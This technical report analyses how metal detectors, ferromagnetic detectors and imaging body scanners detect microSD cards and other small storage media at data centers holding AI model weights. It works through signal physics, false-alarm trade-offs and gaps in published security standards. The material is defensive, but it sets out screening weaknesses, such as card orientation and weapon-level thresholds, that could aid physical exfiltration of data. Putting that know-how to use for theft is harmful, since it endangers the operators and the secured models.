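# How well metal detectors, X-ray machines and body scanners find small storage media

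## Memory cards, screening machines and how detection is scored

Screening for storage media means checking people for memory cards, USB sticks, disk drives and other objects that hold data when they enter or leave a room where computers hold something worth stealing. Data centers do this, as do laboratories that handle secret work. They mostly use equipment first developed for airports, prisons and courthouses, where guards look mainly for weapons. *Metal Detection*, an overview by the US measurement agency NIST of how metal detectors work and how to test them, shows the metal stand-ins that American test standards use for a handgun, a knife, a handcuff key and a .22 caliber round.

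A technician leaving a server hall could carry out up to two terabytes of data on a microSD card in a pocket. The card is about the size of a fingernail and made mostly of plastic and silicon. A machine that passes every weapon test may or may not detect it, and may also stop many people who aren't carrying one.

### The card and its larger relatives

A microSD card measures 15 by 11 by 1 mm and weighs well under half a gram. MiniTool, a maker of disk software, describes it as about a quarter the size of a regular SD card, which is roughly right by area, though it has only about a tenth of the volume. Black molded plastic encloses a thin circuit board and a stack of silicon dies, the chips that store the data. The card has no steel shell or battery. Its metal consists of a row of gold-plated copper contacts on the underside (two rows on some faster cards), the copper traces in the board,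 and wires finer than a hair that connect the dies.

Extra capacity comes from denser or additional dies, which add almost no metal, so a metal detector responds to a 2TB card in practically the same way as to a 64GB card. A 2TB card made with one-terabit dies (about 128GB each) needs sixteen of them in the same one-millimeter body.

The largest microSD cards on the retail market in late 2026 hold 2TB. Jennings (2026), in *Enjoy exceptional value on this 2TB Team Group Pro+ microSD card*, reported one at $289.99 in the November sales. A Lexar range released at the end of April also stops at 2TB, according to Android Central's *Lexar's 2TB Silver Plus made me excited about MicroSD cards again*. SanDisk announced a 4TB microSD card and an 8TB SD card in August 2024 but missed its 2025 release date. Samples were almost ready to ship at the Computex trade show in 2026, according to Digital Camera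 World's *World's first 8TB SD and 4TB microSD cards are coming soon!*. Both cards use SDUC, a newer format for capacities from 2TB to 128TB, which Tom's Hardware notes requires new hardware to read. TechRadar reported that, according to the SD Association, the industry group behind the format, multi-terabyte SDUC cards already ship to some sectors, so an insider may be able to obtain a larger card than shops sell.

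How much capacity a thief needs depends on the data. AI companies worry most about model weights, the numbers set during training that are needed to run a copy of the model. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research institute RAND put some frontier models at 1TB or larger, and one card can already hold 1TB. RAND also warned that a copy with only 4 bits per weight can still perform decently, and that even a portion of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It advised defenders to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the real one. On that assumption, a 1TB model counts as at most 100GB and would fit on a 128GB card, the smallest in the Lexar range. A screening program therefore gains little from focusing on the newest and largest cards.

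Other storage media contain more material for a screening machine to detect. The dimensions below are typical, but USB sticks vary widely.

| Object | Typical size (mm) | Where the metal is |
|---|---|---|
| microSD card | 15 × 11 × 1 | Contacts, thin copper traces |
| SD card | 32 × 24 × 2.1 | Contacts, thin copper traces |
| Bare flash memory chip | 18 × 14 × 1 | Solder balls, thin copper traces |
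| USB stick | 50 × 18 × 8 | Metal shell of the plug, circuit board |
| M.2 solid-state drive | 80 × 22 × 3 | Copper layers of a long circuit board |
| 2.5-inch drive | 100 × 70 × 7 | Usually a metal case; in a hard drive also a motor and magnets |

A 2.5-inch drive has about 300 times the volume of a microSD card, and its case has a large metal surface, so detecting the drive is weak evidence that a machine would detect the card. The bare memory chip is the closest match to the card, though nobody can read it without a controller and suitable electronics.

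### The machines

A walk-through metal detector is a portal with coils in its side panels that create an alternating magnetic field. The electronics measure how much an object that conducts electricity or responds to magnetism disturbs the field. A light and a tone alert the guard, and on models with several detection zones the lights also show roughly where the metal is on the body. The field passes through flesh, and NIST says these portals can find objects in body cavities and under the skin.

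Handheld metal detectors work on the same principle at much shorter range. A guard sweeps the wand a few centimeters from the body and listens for a tone or feels for a vibration. Some models can be set sensitive enough that large dental fillings set them off.

The ferromagnetic detector senses the small change in the surrounding magnetic field when steel or another magnetic material moves past. It sends out no signal of its own and does not respond to copper, gold or aluminum. It responds to different things than a metal detector does, but people easily mix up the two because guards see much the same lights on both.

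Millimeter-wave scanners build an image from short radio waves that pass through clothing and reflect off the skin. On most current models, guards do not see this image. Automated target recognition software searches it for anything that does not belong on a body and marks the location on a generic figure. The German manufacturer Rohde & Schwarz sells such scanners for the entry and exit of server rooms. The company's *Data center security* advertises software trained on USB sticks and SD cards but gives no detection rate.

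A transmission X-ray body scanner sends a low dose of X-rays through the person and measures how much reaches the other side. The operator sees a gray picture in which bone and metal stand out, including objects inside the body. X-ray machines for bags work the same way on a conveyor belt, but they can use more radiation because no person is inside. They usually color the picture by type of material, and the operator decides which bags to open, sometimes with help from software.

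### Detection, false alarms and the setting between them

Whatever a screening machine measures, it alarms when the signal exceeds a level called the detection threshold. A lower threshold makes the machine alarm on weaker signals, whether they come from memory cards or from zippers and shoe parts.

The result for a given object still varies from pass to pass. NIST reports that manufacturers of handheld detectors have seen the signal from a test object change by a factor of 20 to 300 between its best and worst orientation. In a portal, the walker's speed and sway also matter. Testers therefore score a machine on two rates. The detection probability is the share of passes with a target item that cause an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of passes without a target item that cause one. A belt buckle that sets off a metal detector counts as a false alarm, even though the detector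 correctly registered metal, because the guards were looking for something else.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a data center tests its portal with a volunteer carrying one microSD card and no other metal. At the factory setting, the portal alarms on 10 of 100 passes with the card and on 2 of 100 ordinary employees without one. After technicians lower the threshold, it alarms on 80 of 100 passes and on 40 of 100 employees. If 500 people leave at the end of a shift, the first setting produces about 10 false alarms and the second about 200.

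Divestment, which means removing or handing over items such as coats, belts and keys before screening, can lower the false alarm rate. If the rate falls from 40 percent to 10, guards have 50 people to deal with instead of 200, and they can leave the threshold low. Each alarm leads to a secondary search by wand, pat-down or interview, which can also miss cards. If the portal alarms on 80 percent of cards and the guards find half of the cards on the people they search, the checkpoint finds 40 percent of all cards.

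A detection figure cannot be interpreted without the false alarm rate. A gate with no sensor that sounds its alarm at random on 80 percent of passes has an 80 percent detection probability for a microSD card, the same as the sensitive setting above. It also sounds the alarm 80 percent of the time for a handgun or an empty pocket. Only the false alarm rate distinguishes the two gates, and only if the testers measured it at the same threshold and under the same divestment rules as the detection figure. A vendor who quotes detection from the sensitive setting and false alarms from the factory setting is combining two results that the machine cannot achieve at any one setting.

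The volunteer also had to be clean, because a steel belt buckle might have set off the portal on every pass, and the definition would have counted each alarm as a detection of the card. The number of passes affects how precisely the test estimates the true detection rate. With 80 alarms in 100 passes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 71 to 87 percent, and even with ten alarms in ten passes, it could be as low as about 70 percent.

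### What data center operators publish

Microsoft says that everyone who enters the datacenter floor, the area with the servers, goes through full-body metal detection on the way in and again on the way out. It also says that it allows only approved devices onto the floor and that cameras monitor the front and back of every rack. People pass a final checkpoint as they leave the building, which a Microsoft blog post on its Azure cloud service calls an additional security scan. The company does not give the make of the detectors, the smallest object they must find, or a detection or false alarm rate. "Full-body" means only that the detector covers the whole body, so the term could describe a portal set for handguns as well as one set for much smaller objects.

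Phones complicate screening. Microsoft bars visitors from using personal laptops and cell phones, except for emergency calls and note-taking, but allows them in colocation areas. It also forbids anyone to plug a phone into equipment. Where people may carry a phone, a metal detector will alarm on it unless they hand it over first, and guards need a procedure for checking what else might be in the same pocket.

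Amazon has made the boldest statement. At a company conference in 2015, a speaker named Hunter said that the doors to the data halls had metal detectors and that "Nothing can go in or out without setting off an alarm" (Fortune, 2015). Taken literally, that means a detection probability of 100 percent for every object, which a metal detector cannot achieve because it doesn't react to paper or plastic. The wording on Amazon's own site is more cautious. AWS, its cloud division, mentions "detection systems" at building entrances and says that each person needs multi-factor authentication to enter server rooms and a badge to leave them. Elsewhere AWS mentions "threat detection devices" around the area that holds customer data, but doesn't specify the kind.

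Both companies also track their own hardware. Microsoft scans each component into an inventory when it arrives, and AWS says that media that held customer data stay under Amazon's control until staff have securely decommissioned them. These controls work well against the theft of a server's drive, because somebody will notice that it is missing. A memory card that someone brought from home is not in the inventory, so only the screening at the door can catch it.

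### What the AI security standards ask for

RAND's 2024 report on protecting AI models defines five security levels, each a set of measures against a more capable class of attacker. Levels 3 to 5 all cover devices that people carry, but none of their measures specifies the smallest object that screening must find. At Level 3, one option is to let engineers work freely with the model's weights on an isolated network, if security ensures that no electronic storage enters or leaves the room. RAND added that this may become harder over time. Level 4 bans laptops, phones and USB sticks in or near the place where the weights are, but RAND says only that "various technological options" exist for monitoring such bans.

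The omission is odd given how precise the data limits are in the same report. For a completely isolated network at Level 5, RAND allows at most 50GB to leave per month by all routes combined, including physical media. A single 2TB card can hold 40 months of that allowance.

The newer attempt at a Level 5 standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), also doesn't specify the smallest object that must be detected, and nothing in the draft covers searching people. It requires mantraps (small vestibules with interlocking doors) at every entry and exit of the protected zones, two authorized people present at all times, and a constant escort for anyone without the highest internal clearance. Its ban on wireless devices, cameras and microphones does not cover microSD cards.

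This draft is version 0.1 and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and chip design. For the rest, Thiergart and colleagues rely on existing US frameworks, chiefly the government's general catalog of security controls (NIST SP 800-53) and the rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence (ICD 705). Their main defense against theft of the weights is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclave where the weights are stored, and they count on it to hold even if other safeguards fail. But the limit applies to data sent over a cable, so someone who wrote data to a card inside the enclave could bypass it by carrying the card out. They also plan to use encrypted physical media for large transfers between enclaves, so guards at some doors will have to tell approved drives from unapproved ones, which no detector can do.

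RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a purpose-built Level 5 facility with one-way data links and strict partitions. Its summary lists restricted physical access among the operating constraints but does not mention screening people. For now, each operator therefore chooses its own target object. An operator could buy a portal, set it to find handguns and never test it with a memory card without contradicting anything in these documents about the size of object to look for.

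## What physics predicts for metal detectors

An operator who wants to detect microSD cards can estimate their signal before buying a detector. At 10 kHz, a typical frequency for a portal, a coin's signal is about 100 to 40,000 times stronger than the signal from the copper of a card in the same place. The range is wide because the card's signal depends on whether its copper forms one large sheet or many small separate pieces.

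### From transmitter coil to receiver coil

The transmitter coil carries an alternating current, which creates a magnetic field that grows, shrinks and reverses thousands of times a second. By Faraday's law of induction, this changing magnetic field produces an electric field that circles around it. The electric field pushes electrons around closed paths in copper, creating currents called eddy currents, but it drives practically no current in air or plastic.

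Eddy currents produce a secondary magnetic field that alternates at the same frequency as the transmitter's. Some of this field passes through the receiver coil and induces a small voltage there. *Efficient Computation of Magnetic Polarizability Tensor Spectral Signatures for Object Characterisation* (Elgy and Ledger, 2024) describes this process for both portals and wands.

The receiver also picks up the transmitter's field, which is far stronger than the field a small object produces. Rushton, Pyragius and colleagues (2022) canceled the transmitter's field in a laboratory detector at the University of Nottingham with a second coil beside the sensor, improving the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 150 (*Unshielded portable optically pumped magnetometer for the remote detection of conductive objects*).

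*Electromagnetic exposure safety assessment of electromagnetic security gates* (Bai and Lu, 2026) gives a frequency range of 1 to 10 kHz for portals. *Personal medical electronic devices and walk-through metal detector security systems* (Guag, Addissie and Witters, 2017) gives 100 Hz to 10 kHz for portals and 18 kHz to 1.8 MHz for wands. One commercial portal measures between about 8 and 14 kHz, according to *Identification of Metallic Objects using Spectral Magnetic Polarizability Tensor Signatures* (Wilson, Ledger and Lionheart, 2021). A calculation at 10 kHz therefore suits a portal at the upper end of the usual range. The card is easier to detect there than at lower frequencies, because thin copper responds more strongly as the frequency rises.

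The timing of the secondary field also differs between objects. Rushton, Ellis and colleagues explain in *Polarisation of radio-frequency magnetic fields in magnetic induction measurements* (2024) that in a good conductor, the secondary field lags the transmitter's by a quarter of a cycle at low frequencies and by half a cycle at high ones. Steel also magnetizes, which adds a secondary field that is in step with the transmitter's and dominates at low frequencies. A detector that measures timing as well as strength can therefore tell some kinds of metal apart.

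Some portals send pulses instead of a continuous wave, including two of the three that Guag and colleagues measured at the US Food and Drug Administration. A pulsed detector switches off its transmitter and measures the eddy currents as they die away. The currents would last only about a microsecond in a thin copper sheet the size of a microSD card, compared with roughly 200 microseconds in a solid copper coin. The receiver therefore has to recover from the pulse very quickly to detect any of the card's signal.

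### The magnetic polarizability tensor

From a distance, a small object's secondary field looks like that of a tiny bar magnet. The magnet's strength is the induced magnetic moment, which for a single loop equals the current times the loop's area. The moment depends on the direction of the transmitter's field and need not point the same way as that field, so a single number cannot describe the object's response.

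The magnetic polarizability tensor is a three-by-three table that converts the field at the object, in any direction, into the induced magnetic moment. The table is symmetric, so it has six independent entries, each a complex number that gives the strength and timing of the response. The entries depend on the object's size, shape, conductivity and magnetic permeability, and on the frequency of the field (Ledger, Wilson and colleagues, 2020, *Identification of Metallic Objects using Spectral MPT Signatures*). Rotating the object changes the entries predictably, but moving it without rotation does not change them.

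Position enters the signal separately. In simplified form, the receiver voltage V is

V ∝ H_R · M · H_T

where H_T is the transmitter's field at the object, M is the tensor, and H_R is the field that the receiver coil would create at the object if it carried a current instead. For a given object and frequency, a designer can improve the signal only through the two fields.

This description assumes that the field is nearly uniform across the object. Ledger and Lionheart (2018), in *Generalised Magnetic Polarizability Tensors*, point out that this is often untrue in a portal, because people walk close to the coils. The assumption is safer for a 15 mm card than for a long knife.

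A measurement at one frequency also doesn't determine what the object is. Ledger and colleagues proved that at very low frequencies any object has the same tensor as some smooth ellipsoid, and they conjecture that this holds for most solid shapes at other single frequencies. Measuring at many frequencies gives more information. Wilson and colleagues used simulated measurements of this kind to train software to sort metal objects into classes such as coins, keys and weapons.

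### Weak and strong responses

The formulas for two simple shapes are short enough to work by hand. In both formulas, m is the size of the induced moment, in A·m², and H is the strength of the transmitter's field at the object, in A/m.

| Shape | Weak response | Strong-response limit |
|---|---|---|
| Solid sphere | m = (2π/15) σμ₀ω a⁵ H | m = 2π a³ H |
| Thin disc facing the field | m = (π/8) σμ₀ω t a⁴ H | m = (8/3) a³ H |

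The other symbols are:

- σ, the electrical conductivity of the metal, about 5.8 × 10⁷ S/m for copper
- μ₀, the magnetic permeability of empty space, 4π × 10⁻⁷ H/m
- ω, the angular frequency, which is 2π times the frequency in hertz
- a, the radius of the sphere or disc in meters
- t, the thickness of the disc in meters

The disc formula for the weak response comes from adding up the effects of currents in narrow rings. At distance r from the center, the changing field creates an electric field of ½μ₀ωHr. Multiplying by σt gives the current per meter of width, so a ring of radius r and width dr carries a current of ½σμ₀ωtHr dr. The ring encloses an area of πr², and adding up current times area from the center to the edge gives a total proportional to the fourth power of the disc's radius. *Influence of Solar Sails on Magnetic Field Measurements in Space Plasmas* (2025) starts from the same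 induced currents to calculate how a spacecraft's metal sail disturbs its instruments.

The weak formulas hold as long as the eddy currents' own field is small compared with the transmitter's. In thicker or larger pieces of metal, that field cancels most of the transmitter's field inside, and the moment levels off. Higher conductivity or frequency then makes little difference, and the moment depends only on size. Rushton and colleagues give a formula for the sphere that covers all frequencies, including both limits. The disc's moment levels off at the value for a superconducting disc that keeps the field out completely. *Magnetic susceptibility and superfluid density of inhomogeneous superconducting films* (2026) gives the susceptibility of such a disc as 8a/(3πd), where d is its thickness, and multiplying by the volume πa²d gives (8/3)a³.

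### A card, a coin and a drive

At 10 kHz, ω is 6.28 × 10⁴ per second, and for copper σμ₀ω is 4.6 × 10⁶ per square meter. Dividing the moment by the field gives a figure in cubic meters for comparing objects directly.

Suppose first that the copper in a microSD card forms one unbroken disc with a radius of 6 mm and a thickness of 20 µm. The weak formula gives

m/H = (π/8) × 4.6 × 10⁶ × (20 × 10⁻⁶) × (6 × 10⁻³)⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸ m³.

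The strong-response limit for this disc is 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ m³, about twelve times the weak formula's result, so the weak formula applies. Rolled into a ball, the disc's 20 milligrams of copper would give about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ m³, roughly 70 times less than the disc, because the currents would flow in much smaller loops.

Cutting the copper into separate pieces also reduces the response. If the same copper were divided into eight equal round pieces that did not touch, each would have an eighth of the area and a sixty-fourth of the response, and together they would give about 6 × 10⁻⁹ m³. The contacts on a real card are smaller still, and eight copper pads with about the area of typical contacts (0.8 mm in radius) would give only 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ m³ at the same thickness.

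A real card lies between the unbroken disc and the separate contacts. Its circuit board also contains copper traces, and sometimes larger copper areas connected to ground. Even one thin trace can matter if it forms a closed loop. A ring 0.1 mm wide with a radius of 5 mm would give about 2 × 10⁻⁹ m³, some 15 times as much as all eight contacts. The silicon dies add almost nothing, because silicon conducts millions of times worse than copper. Two cards of the same size and capacity could therefore produce very different signals, and only measurements on real cards can narrow the range.

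For a coin with a 12 mm radius, the strong-response limit is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ m³. The table compares the coin with storage media at 10 kHz, treating each object as the largest copper disc that roughly fits inside it. The boards in real media have gaps, so the figures overstate their response.

| Object | Model | m/H (m³) | Relative to the unbroken card |
|---|---|---|---|
| microSD card, contacts only | Eight copper pads, radius 0.8 mm | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1/400 |
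| microSD card, unbroken copper | 20 µm disc, radius 6 mm | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| Bare flash memory chip | 20 µm disc, radius 7 mm | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 |
| SD card | 20 µm disc, radius 12 mm | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 16 |
| M.2 solid-state drive | Three 20 µm discs, radius 11 mm | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 34 |
| Coin | Strong limit, radius 12 mm | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 |
| 2.5-inch drive in a metal case | Strong limit, radius 35 mm | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,500 |

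An M.2 drive usually has several copper layers, which would bring its signal close to the coin's. A USB stick's signal is harder to predict because its plug may have a steel shell, which would also magnetize. Of these objects, only the 2.5-inch drive has a clearly stronger signal than the coin, so a portal that doesn't alarm on loose change is likely to miss most solid-state media too.

Formulas of this kind work reasonably well for solid metal. Rushton and colleagues placed aluminum discs 1 to 5 cm across and 4 mm thick between a transmitter coil and their sensor. The signal grew with the cube of the diameter, as the strong-response limit predicts. When the discs were about halfway between the coil and the sensor, their simple formula gave values 34 percent higher than those measured, partly because it describes a sphere, not a disc. That error is small compared with the 400-fold gap between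 the two models of the card.

### Distance and orientation

Far from a coil, the magnetic field it produces falls with the cube of the distance. A metal detector's signal depends on both the transmitter's field at the object and how well the receiver picks up the object's response. When both coils sit in the same head and the object is far away, the signal therefore falls with the sixth power of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts it by a factor of 64.

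The drop is more gradual close to a coil. On the axis of a round coil with radius R, the field at distance z is proportional to 1/(R² + z²)^(3/2), and the cube law applies only when z is much larger than R. For a wand with a coil radius of 4 cm, moving from 3 to 6 cm away cuts the signal by a factor of 9. At 35 cm, the signal would be about 120,000 times weaker than at 3 cm.

That is roughly the distance from each panel to the middle of a portal, since Bai and Lu give a passage width of about 70 cm. A portal makes up for much of the loss with bigger coils. If its coils have a radius of 25 cm, with the same number of turns and the same current as the wand's, an object 3 cm from the wand gives a signal about 270 times stronger than the same object in the middle of the portal. If the portal's transmitter coil carries ten times the current, the ratio falls to about 27.

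Large coils on both sides also make a portal's sensitivity more even, because an object moving away from one coil approaches the other. On the line between the centers of two such coils, an object 8 cm from one panel gives a signal only about 17 percent stronger than it would in the middle.

The wand's higher frequency is a second advantage. At 100 kHz, the field induces a moment in the card's separate contacts ten times larger than at 10 kHz, and a moment of a given size induces ten times as much voltage in the receiver. The unbroken disc gains a little less because it approaches its strong-response limit. These advantages help only if the guard passes the wand over the right spot.

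Guag and colleagues measured maximum fields of 21.3 to 27.9 A/m in their three portals, at distances of 8 cm or more from the transmitting panel. In a 25 A/m field, the unbroken card disc would produce a secondary field of about one picotesla at a receiver 62 cm away, roughly 30 million times weaker than the field that induces it. The contacts alone would produce a field 400 times weaker than the disc's.

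Rushton and colleagues' sensor had a noise level of about 2 picotesla when averaging for one second. It detected an aluminum disc 1.5 cm across, roughly the length of a microSD card, about 25 cm from both the coil and the sensor, with a signal about 20 times the noise. But the disc was 4 mm thick. The unbroken card model in the same position would produce at most about a twenty-fourth of that signal, which is no more than the noise. A portal's receiver coils are much larger than this sensor and may pick up weaker fields, but they have less time to measure a person walking through.

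The signal from a thin conductor also depends on its orientation. *Lenz effect in conductive nonmagnetic objects moved in MRI environments* (2025) notes that only the field component perpendicular to a thin plate drives eddy currents in it. One entry in the tensor is therefore much larger than the others. If the transmitter's and receiver's fields both point across the passage, turning the card 60 degrees from face-on leaves a quarter of the signal, and turning it edge-on leaves almost none.

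The direction of a portal's field varies from place to place, so it changes at the card as a person walks through. One of the portals that Guag and colleagues measured had several transmitters in its panel. Tests should therefore cover several orientations and heights, because a single pass with the card flat against the chest facing a panel would show only the portal's best performance.

### Why a lower threshold catches belts and shoes

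Electrical noise sets the lowest usable threshold. Wilson and colleagues name amplifiers, stray voltages and electrical coupling to nearby material as sources of this noise. Averaging more measurements reduces it but takes time, and a person walking at 1 m/s spends only about a second in and around the portal.

The noise left after filtering roughly follows a bell curve. If technicians set the threshold four standard deviations above zero, noise alone exceeds it in about 3 of 100,000 readings. An object whose average signal equals the threshold sets off the alarm on half of its passes, and one whose signal is one standard deviation higher does so on 84 percent. The portal cannot reliably detect a card whose signal is smaller than the noise unless the threshold is set so low that the alarm sounds constantly.

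Metal detectors also pick up signals from their surroundings. Paulter (2002), in *The National Institute of Justice Standards for Hand-Held and Walk-Through Metal Detectors*, lists radios and other electronics, metal in walls and floors, moving metal doors, and the human body as sources. The body conducts poorly, but a torso is large enough to produce a significant signal. To imitate body tissue, Guag and colleagues used salt water with a conductivity of about 0.27 S/m, about 200 million times lower than copper's. The response of a sphere grows with the fifth power of its radius, so a sphere of this salt water with a radius of 15 cm has a response of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ m³ at 10 kHz, 14 times that of the unbroken card.

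A detector cannot use timing to distinguish the card from the torso, because both respond weakly and so their signals lag by about a quarter of a cycle. Raising the frequency does not help much either, because both signals grow with it. A wand has less of this problem because its small coil reaches only the nearest tissue. A sphere of tissue with a radius of 4 cm gives about one-fiftieth of the signal from the unbroken card, though still more than the contacts alone.

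Ordinary personal metal gives larger signals again. The estimates below use the same formulas at 10 kHz:

- A brass house key, with a head 14 mm across, gives about 20 times the signal of the unbroken card.
- A solid metal jeans button 17 mm across gives about 35 times as much.
- A belt buckle 4 cm across gives about 450 times as much.

Steel underwires and the steel strips in some shoe soles respond mainly by magnetizing. According to an article in Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine, magnetic objects respond most when the field runs along their longest dimension. If the 0.4 cm³ of steel in an underwire magnetizes to only ten times the strength of the field, its signal is about 90 times that of the unbroken card.

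A portal sensitive enough to alarm on a card will therefore also alarm on nearly everyone who wears such items. Weapon screening uses a higher threshold. Paulter describes a requirement that portals for larger weapons alarm on the weapon but not on wristwatches, belt buckles or eyeglasses, with at most 5 alarms in 25 passes. A portal designed to do this well will not alarm on a microSD card.

Better signal analysis can only partly reduce the conflict. Elgy and Ledger note that a small object nearby can give the same signal as a larger one farther away. By the coil formula above, a coin 10 cm from the wand matches the unbroken card at 3 cm. Detectors that measure the full tensor at several frequencies can separate some of these cases, but Wilson and colleagues put the error of such measurements at 1 to 5 percent. Even a 1 percent error in a belt buckle's signal is more than four times the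 unbroken card's entire signal.

People can remove belts, keys and watches before screening, but they can't easily remove buttons, zippers, underwires and shoe parts. A site that wants to set its portal's alarm threshold near the signal from a memory card would probably have to issue metal-free clothing and shoes, and the body would still produce a signal of its own.

### Ferromagnetic detectors

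People often call metal detectors magnetometers, but Paulter points out that this is wrong, because a magnetometer measures magnetic fields and a metal detector creates one. A ferromagnetic detector is a magnetometer, and the field it measures is mostly the Earth's, which is 30 to 60 microtesla.

Steel distorts this field because the Earth's field magnetizes it and because it may also carry permanent magnetization from manufacture or from contact with a magnet. The detector registers only changes, so a steel beam in the wall does not set it off, but moving doors, elevators and carts can cause false alarms.

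The detector has no transmitter whose field weakens on the way to the object, so its signal falls only with the cube of the distance. Doubling the distance cuts the signal by a factor of 8 instead of 64. Brass keys and aluminum buckles don't set it off, but steel underwires and shoe parts do, so it avoids only some of the false alarms that a sensitive portal gives.

A microSD card contains very little material that such a detector can find. The most likely magnetic material is nickel, because manufacturers commonly plate gold contacts over a nickel layer a few micrometers thick. Small capacitors inside the card may contain a little more.

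Whether the nickel is magnetic depends on its composition. Coin World's *Weak attraction to magnet often spells trouble for collectors* (2013) notes that pure nickel coins stick to a magnet, but the only American coins that should are the steel cents of 1943. The American five-cent coin is 25% nickel, but its copper suppresses the magnetism. Phosphorus has a similar effect in some kinds of nickel plating, so cards from different production lines may differ in how magnetic they are.

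A nickel layer 4 µm thick under the eight contacts would have a volume of about 0.06 mm³. If fully magnetized, the best case for detection, it would change the field by about 6 nanotesla at 10 cm and 0.2 nanotesla at 30 cm. If only the Earth's field magnetized it, the change at 10 cm would be about 0.05 nanotesla, roughly a millionth of the Earth's field. One gram of steel has about 2,000 times the volume of this nickel. A ferromagnetic detector is therefore much better suited to finding phones and hard drives, which contain magnets and steel, than to finding memory cards.

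The same nickel can also raise a card's signal in an ordinary metal detector. If it magnetizes to between 10 and 100 times the strength of the transmitter's field, it adds roughly 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 6 × 10⁻⁹ m³ to the card's response, or 5 to 50 times what the copper contacts contribute. The nickel responds most strongly when the field runs along the face of the card, where the copper gives almost no signal. Its signal would still be at most about an eighth of the unbroken copper disc's and less than a hundredth of a house key's.

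## What physics predicts for X-ray and millimeter-wave scanners

Metal detectors respond only to the metal in a microSD card. Scanners that form an image also respond to its plastic and silicon, which make up nearly all of its volume, and they show where the signal comes from. A card leaves only a small mark in every kind of image described below. In the image from a common type of airport body scanner, it covers about three cells by two, and in an X-ray image it casts a shadow about 6 percent darker than its surroundings.

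### How a millimeter-wave scanner builds its image

The US aviation regulator funded the first millimeter-wave scanners in the early 1990s to find composite handguns and plastic or liquid explosives, which metal detectors miss. *New Improvements to Millimeter-Wave Body Scanners*, by McMakin, Sheen and colleagues, describes the design that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed in that work and that L-3 later sold to airports as the ProVision.

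The scanner has no lens. An antenna sends out a weak wave at one frequency, and a receiver records the strength of the reflection and its phase, meaning the point in its cycle at which it arrives. The scanner repeats this at many frequencies and from many positions. A computer then works through the space around the person point by point. If a point lies at distance R from an antenna, a reflection from it travels 2R and arrives with a phase delay of 4πfR/c, where f is the frequency and c is the speed of light. The computer removes that delay from every measurement and adds up the results:

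brightness = | Σ s · exp(i4πfR/c) |

Here s is the recorded signal, and the sum runs over all antenna positions and frequencies. If something at that point reflects the waves, the terms line up and the sum is large. If nothing is there, they mostly cancel. (When separate antennas send and receive, the sum of the two distances replaces 2R.)

According to *Towards Large-scale Single-shot Millimeter-wave Imaging for Low-cost Security Inspection* (2023), a scanner working at around 30 GHz with a resolution of 5 mm needs about 10,000 antennas. The ProVision avoids the expense of so many antennas by moving a column of them around the person. Rohde & Schwarz builds flat panels with no moving parts. According to the company's *Security through technology*, each panel has 3,008 transmitters and 3,008 receivers and measures every transmitter-receiver pair at 128 frequencies, which makes about 1.2 billion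 measurements in 32 milliseconds.

### Resolution in depth and across the body

Two surfaces a distance d apart along the line of sight return waves whose paths differ by 2d. As the scanner sweeps its frequency through a bandwidth B, the two returns drift against each other by 2dB/c cycles. The computer can separate them once they have drifted by about one full cycle, so the depth resolution is

d = c/2B.

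Resolution across the body depends on the wavelength and on how widely spread the viewing directions are. Suppose the antennas view a point from directions that span an angle θ. Moving the point sideways by x lengthens the round trip to the antenna at one extreme by 2x·sin(θ/2) and shortens it by the same amount at the other. Setting the difference between the two equal to one wavelength λ gives

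x = λ/(4 sin(θ/2)).

At an angle of 60 degrees, this is half a wavelength. McMakin and colleagues give both formulas and say that half a wavelength is easy to achieve.

The US National Academies reported in 2017 that the only two body scanner models then in use at American airports, both ProVisions, worked at 24–30 GHz. The newer Pro:Vision 3 uses 20–40 GHz, according to Microwave Journal's *mmWave and UWB Security Screening Systems*, and Rohde & Schwarz scanners use 70–80 GHz. *Wide-Bandwidth, Wide-Beamwidth, High-Resolution, Millimeter-Wave Imaging for Concealed Weapon Detection* (Sheen, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) studied bands up to 75–105 GHz. The table applies the two formulas to each band, with a viewing angle of 60 degrees. A cell is a square whose sides equal the sideways resolution.

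| Band | Depth resolution | Sideways resolution | Cells filled by a 15 × 11 mm card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–30 GHz | 25 mm | 5.6 mm | 5 |
| 20–40 GHz | 7.5 mm | 5 mm | 7 |
| 70–80 GHz | 15 mm | 2 mm | 41 |
| 75–105 GHz | 5 mm | 1.7 mm | about 60 |

Rohde & Schwarz gives its scanner's resolution as about 1.9 mm, which agrees well with the formula and raises the count to 46 cells. A wider viewing angle would also improve resolution in the older 24–30 GHz band. At 90 degrees, the beamwidth of the laboratory's newer antennas, a scanner in that band would resolve 3.9 mm and the card would fill about 11 cells.

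At 24–30 GHz, a phone measuring 150 by 70 mm fills about 340 cells, enough to show its shape clearly. The card fills five, enough to detect an object but not to identify it, because every cell touches the card's edge. At 70–80 GHz the card is about eight cells long and six wide, so a rectangular outline could appear in the image.

### What a card 1 mm thick adds to the image

No scanner in the table comes close to resolving the card's thickness. A scanner would need a bandwidth of 150 GHz to separate the card's front from skin directly behind the card. Over the 6 GHz of the older airport band, the phase difference between reflections from the two surfaces changes by only 4 percent of a cycle.

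The card can still change the image. Depth resolution limits how well the scanner separates two surfaces, but the scanner can locate a single surface much more precisely from the phase of the reflected wave. If the card's metal reflects the wave 1 mm in front of the skin, the round trip is 2 mm shorter, which shifts the phase by 65 degrees at 27 GHz and by half a cycle at 75 GHz. It is hard to predict where the skin would have been without the card, because bodies differ by far more than a millimeter and move as people breathe, so software has to look for an abrupt step in the surface.

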